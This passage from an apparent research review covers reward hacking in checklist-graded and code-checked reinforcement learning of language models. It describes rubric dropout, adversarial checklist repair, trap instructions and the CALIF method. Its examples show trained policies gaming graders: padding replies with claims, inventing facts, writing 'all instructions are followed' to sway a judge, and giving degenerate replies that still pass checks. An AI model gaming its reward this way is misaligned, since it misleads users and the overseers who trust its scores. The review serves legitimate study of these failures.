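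The panel found no decline during training in the quality of replies written with the checklist. Such a decline would have made the signal misleading, because the gap could have closed without any improvement. In medicine, those replies scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, far above the 0.38 that the policy reached without seeing the checklist. Longer replies don't explain the pattern either, since replies grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

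The gap may measure much less for instruction following. The medical checklist contains facts that aren't in the prompt, so seeing it changes the reply a great deal. But a checklist that only splits a user's instruction into questions adds little to the prompt, so the gap could be close to zero before training starts, even if the policy often breaks the instruction.

### Hiding some of the items

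*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tries to prevent hacking without a better judge. At every training step, it randomly leaves some of each checklist's items out of the reward, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining items that the judge passes. The judge still grades the whole list, so this adds no judging.

All replies in a GRPO group must have the same items hidden. If one hotel reply were scored on the reviews and another on the summary, comparing their scores would be little help in judging which was better. The method makes a new random selection at the next step. Tests always use the full checklist.

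The researchers propose that a fixed checklist rewards the same shortcut at every step. A policy might learn to open every reply with a bulleted list because the judge then marks "well organized" as met, whatever the list contains. If that item is sometimes hidden, the shortcut doesn't always raise the score, while a reply that is better in many ways usually still scores higher.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose one reply is 4 points ahead of its group's average because of a single item, and another is 4 points ahead because of four items that contribute 1 point each. If each item has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points. But the lead from one item is always either 0 or 4, while the lead from four items is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. More generally, if f is the chance of hiding an item:

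variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

The lead from one item has a variance of 4, and the lead from four items has a variance of 1. Hiding items therefore makes the reward for a narrow advantage less predictable. It doesn't reduce that reward relative to others on average, so it's not obvious why the policy would stop learning the shortcut. The researchers offer this argument as an intuition, not an established explanation. The argument also suggests a weakness, because a sentence that persuades the judge to pass every item would earn full credit whichever items were hidden.

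To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge, again on medicine and science. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded replies to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The averages for steps 400 to 600 were:

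| Share of items hidden | Medicine: Claude's score | Medicine: false credits | Science: Claude's score | Science: false credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The false credit rate here is the percentage of all items that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected, so it is not comparable with the exploitation rate, which covers only new credits. Dropout reduced false credits, but the weak judge still wrongly passed more than a third of the medical items. Dropout changed the best score during training little in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. Most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak, and it lasted when the researchers continued training to two full passes through the data.

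The gains in science look more reliable than those in medicine. Across three model sizes and two dropout rates, all six science runs with dropout beat the run without it, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. In medicine, the differences ranged from 0 to 3.0 points. The researchers trained almost every configuration only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the items hidden. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The reported gain of 3.0 points uses the higher score; the lower score would give a loss of 0.1.

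Hiding items individually works less well when several items test almost the same thing. If each of the hotel checklist's three summary items has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and hides or keeps each group as a whole, so the three would disappear together half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the published comparisons. The researchers trained the medical model twice with each method. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later runs, and in the earlier runs Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

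The researchers recommend hiding between 30% and 50% of the items. At 60%, the medical score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell to 27.7, half a point below the score without dropout. That difference could be chance, but they suspect that the remaining items no longer covered everything that makes a good reply. If they are right, short checklists may tolerate less dropout. The medical lists averaged about 30 items, so hiding 60% left about 12, which is still more than the hotel instruction's full checklist.

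## What happens when the checklist leaves something out?

If no checklist item covers what is wrong with a reply, a judge can answer every item correctly and still give the reply full marks. Regrading the items with better judges won't reveal this, because they will give the same correct answers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had strong models compare replies twice, once with the checklist and once without it.

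### The same judges with and without the checklist

On 500 medical prompts, they compared replies from the policy they had trained with the strong judge against replies from the untrained model it started from. The three models on the reference panel judged each pair. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both ways of judging produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the checklist and lost without it. The training judge's errors can't explain this split, because the panel favored the trained model when it applied the checklist.

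Without the checklist, the panel also rated each reply from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Each of the three models, taken alone, also rated the trained model's replies as more complete but worse overall.

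A better training judge reduced the damage without preventing it. Replies also grew less under the better judge:

| Training run | Growth in reply length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The −0.95 for medicine with the strong judge differs slightly from the −1.02 above, apparently because these ratings came from GPT-5.4 alone. The trained model did best in science with the strong judge, but even there it won only 37.6% of comparisons without the checklist.

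### Why extra content pays

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in what the checklists contain. An author can list the facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every way in which an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. To measure the imbalance, they had a language model sort the 12,956 items on the 500 checklists:

| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
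|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The top five rows reward a reply for containing something and carry 90.2% of the weight. The bottom two, which require content to be correct or absent, carry 8.6%. Disclaimers improved most and are also the easiest thing to add to any medical answer.

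A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. The checklists average 26 items, so a typical item is worth about 4% of the reward, as are all the correctness items together. Suppose the policy adds a paragraph that meets one more item but includes a false claim. If the reply had no errors before, the gain and the loss roughly cancel. If it already had one, it had already failed the item "contains no medically incorrect statements", so the new error doesn't lower the reward. The untrained model earned only 36% of the weight for correctness, so many of its replies probably already contained an error.

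Average reply length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt across checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. Replies that met more of the items asking for content tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these items (−0.01). Replies that met more of them therefore contained more errors because they made more claims, and each claim was about as reliable as before.

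### How far to trust the judges without a checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They did not train a second policy on checklists that give more weight to faults, which would test the explanation directly.

The judges without a checklist also had detailed instructions. Their prompt defined conciseness as the absence of padding, and they had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The rating for factual correctness depended on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. A reply three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. Some readers would prefer the longer reply anyway, but nobody asked readers which they preferred. The comparison shows that two sets of instructions led the same models to opposite preferences, and only the set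 without the checklist mentioned padding.

With other instructions, a judge without a checklist can err in the opposite direction. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier studies in which judges favored long, flattering or self-praising replies. Such a judge might have preferred the trained model with or without the checklist.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose items the model had never trained on. Training had raised the model's HealthBench score, but the panel's overall rating, given without the checklist, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A higher score on an expert checklist from outside the training data therefore doesn't prove that replies have improved overall.

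The decline was much smaller than on the other medical prompts. A likely reason is that replies to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues instead connect the smaller decline with HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight concerns faults. But that balance can't explain the ratings, because the policy did not train on HealthBench's checklists and the judges did not see them.

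### A short brief and a bad reply

Omissions should do less harm in a checklist split from a user's instruction than in a medical one. Such a checklist mostly contains what the user asked for, and users often set limits, such as a maximum length, that stop a reply from growing. In Rao and Callison-Burch's small experiment with AdvancedIF prompts, replies became a third shorter. But users seldom state what they take for granted, such as that a notice should contain no invented facts.

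Suppose a building manager asks for a polite notice of under 80 words, telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday morning, apologizing, and suggesting how to prepare. The checklist has five items:

1. Is the notice polite?
2. Is it under 80 words?
3. Does it say that the water will be off on Tuesday morning?
4. Does it apologize?
5. Does it suggest how to prepare?

The policy writes:

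> Dear residents, thank you for being such wonderful neighbors. We are very sorry for the inconvenience, but the water will be off on Tuesday morning because of a burst main. Please fill some bottles the night before. Once again, we are very sorry that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Tap water may be unsafe to drink until Friday, so please boil it. Thank you, wonderful neighbors!

A perfect judge would pass all five items. The notice has 69 words and is very polite. But the manager never mentioned a burst main or unsafe water, and residents who believed the notice would boil their water for days. A plain notice with the same useful information would also get 5/5, so GRPO would not reinforce it more than this one.

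In this example, the checklist neither penalizes nor rewards the invention. Training makes an unlisted fault more common when the fault also helps replies meet listed items, as extra claims did in medicine. Here, the advice to boil water could earn credit for item 5 as a second suggestion if the judge overlooked the bottles.

A sixth item, "Does the notice avoid facts that the manager did not supply?", would lower the bad notice's score to 5/6. Developers couldn't use this item with methods that require every item to quote the instruction. Some developers add a fixed item on relevance and tone to every checklist. That item might catch the repetition, but it doesn't mention invented facts.

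Developers can also write a standard set of checklist items for known faults. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method called RIFL that does this, and criticizes this approach because someone has to write the items. The paper's own method hides items at random, which cannot add a missing item.

### Adding items during training

A developer can instead wait for faults to appear and then add items for them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate this. In its example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only checklist item is that the reply mentions limewater turning milky. A reply that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full credit, and one that usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets nothing extra. Both the fault and the merit are easy to see when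 the replies are side by side.

At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight replies to the prompt, and a comparison model writes another eight. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the replies in pairs and writes items for differences that the checklist doesn't cover. It must base each item on something in one of the replies, and it looks for signs of reward hacking.
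3. A model merges overlapping items, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the policy's replies on the old and new items together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how far an incomplete checklist can mislead training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over all the items that matter, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy. Then:

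error in the gradient ≤ (typical size of the policy's gradient terms) × (total weight of the missing items)

Adding items that users care about lowers the bound. If o3-mini proposes an item that users don't care about, that item would add an error that the bound doesn't account for.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written checklists of about ten items each. Language models judged the results, shown here as win rates:

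| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| One overall score | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human checklists | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human checklists and the fixed item | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| New items from single replies | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| New items from pairs, with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
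| New items from pairs, with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written checklists alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. This suggests that even human-written checklists can make replies to everyday requests longer without making them better.

The table also helps to show what the fixed item does, which the paper that introduced it left open. Adding the item lowered the raw AlpacaEval score but raised the corrected score by 2.3 points, as expected if the item discouraged unnecessary content. New items from pairs did much better than the fixed item on the raw score, but led by only 0.1 or 1.2 points on the corrected score, depending on the comparison model.

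The method may partly recreate the imbalance it is meant to correct. In one published example, the task is to find an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal. The human checklist includes penalties for specific chemical mistakes, such as a molecule that cannot exist. The method added 13 items after comparing replies with the starting model's. One requires a concise reply, but others require purification steps, reaction monitoring, advice on larger-scale production and a cost analysis. Several of these combine requirements, and judges often give false credit on such items. Rezaei and colleagues found that 7.69% of all the new items fell under a theme they call holistic evaluation and anti-gaming, which includes an item against needless enumeration.

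### Attacking the checklist before training

A policy has to produce a fault before online comparison can find it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faults in advance by having a language model attack the checklist. Their October 2026 method repeats four steps:

1. An attacker sees the request and the checklist. It writes a complete reply that should pass every item but fail the task, and states what is wrong with the reply.
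2. The judge grades the reply. The attack continues only if every item passes.
3. A second judge, which does not see the checklist, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the checklist. The revision stands only if the attacking reply now fails an item and a reviewer finds that the checklist still covers the other valid requirements.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original checklist covers only the name, and the repaired one adds the location. For the water notice, an attacker could invent a burst main, and the repair model could then add a checklist item against invented facts.

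Yang and colleagues tested the checklists on nine sets of paired replies in which one reply was known to be better. With checklists that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the request, the judge picked the better reply 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Attack and repair raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The gains were largest, at 12 to 13 points, on the JudgeBench sets for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They were about 4 points on the two chat sets, which are closer to ordinary instruction following.

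Both parts of the attack mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing a reply, the average was 71.7%. When it wrote a reply that passed the checklist but did not try to include a fault, and no judge confirmed one, the average was 72.8%. Asking a model to criticize its own checklist is evidently much less useful than asking it to write a faulty reply that still passes.

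The repaired checklists were hardly longer. On JudgeBench, the average rose from 4.36 items to 4.66, so many repairs must have reworded or replaced items. This keeps the list of things to include from growing, but it also means that few checklists gained an item for every fault a policy might discover.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on checklists for 2,000 real requests from WildChat. Their checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

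| Checklists used in training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.9 | 53.5 |
| Written directly | 30.2 | 54.1 |
| Best rival method | 32.4 | 55.2 |
| Attacked and repaired | 33.6 | 56.6 |

For this model, a rival called ChasingTail scored slightly higher before the corrections but fell behind after them. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their method reduces hacking, since writing longer and more heavily formatted replies is a common way to exploit a checklist. A comparison with and without the checklist, like the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, would be more direct evidence.

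The method also depends on the judge that confirms faults. The same model serves as generator, attacker, repairer and judge, so a fault it doesn't recognize will remain after every round. Attacking the checklist and adding items during training address different gaps, and a developer could do both.

### Requests that no honest reply can fulfil

Sometimes the stated requirements are the problem. *ImpossibleRubrics*, from September 2026, tests generated checklists on 169 tasks in which a user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. An honest reply has to say so, which will disappoint the user.

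In one task, the user asks for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must not hedge and must be fully faithful to the documents, which report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point checklist that gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials means no probability of prevention. A reply of 0.0% got 100 points, while an honest reply that refused to give a number got 36. Adding an item about evidence would not be enough to fix this checklist, because the honest reply would still lose the 30 points for a single, unhedged percentage.

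The researchers tested eleven models as checklist writers. For each task, Claude Opus 5 saw the checklist and wrote an attacking reply, meant to score as high as possible whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this reply and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacking reply against a certificate, which lists what an honest reply must acknowledge and may not claim. The attack succeeded if the reply violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

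On 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of the checklists by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three earlier checklist writers had failed on them, attack success rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic checklist that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. The researchers suggest that specific items can show an attacker exactly which false claims to make.

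Checklists made from the certificates failed on none of the 45. This shows that a suitable checklist can resist the attacker, but the result partly follows from the test's design, because the same certificates determined what counted as a violation.

A reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the three comparisons.

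The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges what is dishonest. The researchers kept 45 checklists, attacks and scores fixed and replaced only the model that checked for violations. Opus 5 counted 15 attacks as successful, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 30, and GPT-5.6-sol counted 34.

The checklists did much better when replies were not written to exploit them. A model that never saw the checklists wrote five replies to each of 18 hard tasks, and the researchers selected the reply with the highest checklist score for each task. In five tasks, all five replies were dishonest, so no checklist could have selected an honest one. In the other 13, the selected reply was always honest. Overall, 27.8% of the selected replies violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Picking the best of five puts far less optimization pressure on a checklist than hundreds of steps of GRPO,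 and the researchers did not train a model on these checklists.

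## Are rewards checked by code harder to exploit?

Models exploit rewards from code too, usually by meeting the constraint and neglecting the request. Even when the program checks the constraint correctly, a bad answer can earn full reward because the reward doesn't measure the answer's quality.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example of a model exploiting a reward checked by code. A user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The reply must use the word "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", highlight at least six sections, and run to at least 972 words. After training on the results of code checks, the model wrote those five words over and over in bold. This repetition meets the keyword, highlighting and length requirements without addressing the user's question.

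Researchers build prompts for code-checked rewards by attaching checkable constraints to existing requests. Few users would ask for some of these combinations, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that the results can seem contrived. But a policy can exploit the check even when the constraint barely interferes with the request. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a user wants an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. Before training, the model gave an explanation that met the constraint, and a judge rated it 7 out of 10. After training, it replied with only the word "config", which also passes the check but which the judge rated 1.

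### What happens to the answers

Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train five model configurations with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, each on about 95,000 prompts. Each prompt carried one to five constraints that code could check, and the reward was the share of constraints met. On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, programs checked the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request with its constraint removed. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

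Some of that loss is unavoidable. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible summary will read badly to a judge that isn't shown the rule. Replies that failed the check before training and passed it afterwards lost 2.05 points on average. But replies that passed both times also lost 1.26 points, and the constraint can't be the cause, because the untrained model had already met it with better answers.

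The replies also shrank. Qwen3-1.7B's average reply fell from 485 tokens to 152, whereas training on medical checklists had made replies several times longer. Both changes make sense as ways to earn reward, since a short reply has fewer chances to break a rule about word use and a long one has more chances to include something a checklist asks for.

Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar loss in Tülu 3. Training on code checks cut its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score in school mathematics fell by only about one point. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of released open models. They compared three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. That training also included other tasks, so the instruction checks may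 not be the only cause.

Training with only code-checked rewards also hurt performance on soft requirements. Across three benchmarks that include them, the trained model beat the untrained one in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On one of these benchmarks, Tülu 3's score for format and length rose from 51.4 to 55.4, but its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) likewise reports that gains from code-checked rewards were mostly on constraints such as format, punctuation and length, with little improvement on constraints that depend on meaning.

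### Overfitting to the trained constraints

A policy can also learn to meet the particular constraints it trains on without learning to follow constraints in general. Here too, the training reward makes the policy look better than it is, though this isn't quite hacking, since the policy does meet the constraints it has practiced.

Tülu 3 initially scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained it further on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of them in IFBench, its scores rose to 92.2 and 44.6. The IFBench constraints are harder by design, so overfitting does not explain all of the remaining gap.

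An experiment that varied the numbers in constraints gives clearer evidence of overfitting. For a rule such as "at most N sentences", the researchers trained a model with N from 20 to 40 and tested it with N from 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better. Developers can therefore reduce this overfitting by varying the constraints, which takes little extra work when a program does the checking.

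### Traps for shortcuts

*IFDECORATOR* measures exploitation directly with trap instructions. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the format with the word "title" as a placeholder. A policy that only tries to satisfy the check can copy the placeholder. The traps detect four such shortcuts: copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the reply uses at least one of these shortcuts. The traps never affect the reward, so the policy isn't trained to avoid them.

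When scripts alone supplied the reward, the hack rate rose as high as 65.7%. In one published example, a user asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative and wanted the answer in capital letters with at least two italicized parts. The policy answered, "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY".

The remedy is a judge called IntentCheck, which assesses whether the reply does what the user wanted, ignoring the strict constraints. A reply earns its reward only if it passes IntentCheck and every other check. According to the paper, IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without it, hacking was common even though the model scored 90.0% on IFEval, so a developer could not have detected the problem from that score.

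The reward also included checklists for soft requirements, graded by a language model. Removing these checklists raised the hack rate slightly, and the researchers suggest that judged criteria may be harder to exploit than scripts. The evidence is thin because the difference was small and the hack rate covered only four shortcuts, all of them tricks for fooling scripts, so a reply that won over the judge by praising itself would not have counted as a hack.

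The grading prompt may explain why those checklists helped so little. The judge is instructed to consider only the target constraint, so it could correctly approve the style of a reply that did not answer the request. IntentCheck also uses a judge, but its judge is asked about the whole request.

### Putting answer quality back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model to the code checks. A reply that earned any reward from the checks gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6. The IFBench score was 30.0, compared with 44.6 for code checks alone, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, though they describe the loss in instruction following as slight. Part of the difference may come from training length, since this run had 1,100 steps and their runs typically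 had about 2,000.

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect answer quality without a judge or a reward model. Their method, CALIF, relies on how probable the untrained model finds a reply when it sees only the request:

1. Before training, the model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token of both replies, given the request alone. The first value becomes a lower bound and the second an upper bound.
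3. During training, a reply between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A reply below the lower bound keeps the program's reward without the bonus, and a reply above the upper bound gets nothing.

A reply such as "config" is an improbable answer to the request, so it misses the bonus. The upper bound is there because the researchers first tried rewarding probability without a limit, and the policy exploited that as well. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench were:

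| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Answer rating | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Code and unlimited probability bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Repeated phrases are highly probable, so the unlimited bonus produced long, repetitive replies that were even worse than those from code alone. The bonus was calculated exactly, without a judge, but the policy still learned to raise it without improving the answer.

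CALIF preserved answer quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain in constraint satisfaction. A common alternative, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, lost nearly all of it. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to keep the rating at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.0%.

They also gave the 0.1 bonus to passing replies that a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated above its average. For Tülu 3, code plus the judge beat code alone on eight of the nine measures from the three broader benchmarks, all except format. For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, it did so on six of the nine. Even this small bonus reversed some of the damage, although language models do much of the grading on those benchmarks and may favor the same kinds of replies as the training judge. CALIF did better still on most measures.

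### Training with code, a judge or both

In the VERIF ablation by Peng and colleagues, training with a judge alone beat training with code checks alone on both IFEval and CFBench, and combining the two worked best.

With code alone, the training reward stayed low and rose little over the first 200 steps, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of hard constraints. With a judge alone, the reward was higher and climbed faster, possibly because a judge is easier to "fit or hack". Test scores on IFEval, which is graded by code, show that part of the climb was real learning.

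But this ablation can't show which checker is harder to exploit. Most requirements in the training data are soft, so the run with code alone left most of them out of the reward. It would probably have scored lower on CFBench even if the programs were impossible to exploit.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which used DPO for training, found little difference between scoring by programs alone and by a judge alone. The share of FollowBench replies that met every requirement was 73.6% with programs, 73.8% with the judge and 75.3% with both. Even on format, the judge alone scored higher than programs alone, at 68.7 compared with 62.7.

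Leaving out the programs helped the base model on both FollowBench and Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, it scored 27.1 without the programs and 21.6 with them. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a base model writes more nonsense, which programs often can't recognize, as with the garbled Spanish greeting.

### Errors that stay put and errors that depend on wording

People can at least find and correct a program's mistakes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that requires at least four "#" characters, but whose checking function could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas. The researchers revised such cases, and each needs revising only once.

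Programs that check simple constraints also tend to be too strict. *CAPITU* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark, reports an audit of 100 verdicts in which people agreed with the program on 92. In the other eight, the program rejected a reply that a person accepted, and these errors came from three functions. None of the 53 passes was wrong, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false passes could still be around 5%. The replies also did not come from a policy trained to exploit those functions.

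More complicated programs do worse. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official graders of benchmarks for AI agents and finds that they are more often too lenient than too strict. In 36 of 106 coding tasks, the checks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. A judge model used by another benchmark changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. By these counts, the programs were not clearly more accurate than the judge, but a developer can read and rewrite the code responsible for each of their defects.

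Faulty checks are also easier to repair when there are fewer programs. A correction to one of IFEval's 25 templates applies to every prompt that uses it. VERIF's training data contains roughly 30,000 hard constraints, each with its own check, so correcting one program may fix only one item. Developers can automate part of the search for faulty programs, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows how to test checking programs for false passes before training begins.

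If a checker always makes the same error, a policy that exploits it is rewarded every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies systematic errors in checkers for tasks other than instruction following. When the checker wrongly rejected some answers because of their format, the policy learned to avoid that format, and the error only slowed training. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, the policy moved toward such answers. By about step 50, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer, and training stalled.

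A judge's mistakes are harder to list than a code checker's because they can depend on any wording in the reply, and there is no short list of functions to inspect. He et al. saw policies mislead their judge with "all instructions are followed", and blocking that sentence would not block its paraphrases. Retraining a judge to fix one weakness may also change its verdicts on other replies.

None of this helps with requirements that nobody wrote down. The program that passed "config" had no bug, and a perfect judge would also have passed that reply if asked only whether any word appeared more than five times. A developer can add the item "does the reply explain the function?", but checking that item requires a judge.

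It is unknown which of these weaknesses is larger, because none of these studies trains equally hard against code and a judge and measures exploitation of both. Dash and colleagues came close when they trained a model on the same checkable constraints with verdicts from programs and with verdicts from a judge, but their main test was IFEval, where "config" would get full marks. A fair comparison would use the same policy, prompts, requirements and number of training steps for both checkers, and people would then read the replies for tricks against either one. It could cover only hard constraints, because no program reliably checks soft requirements.
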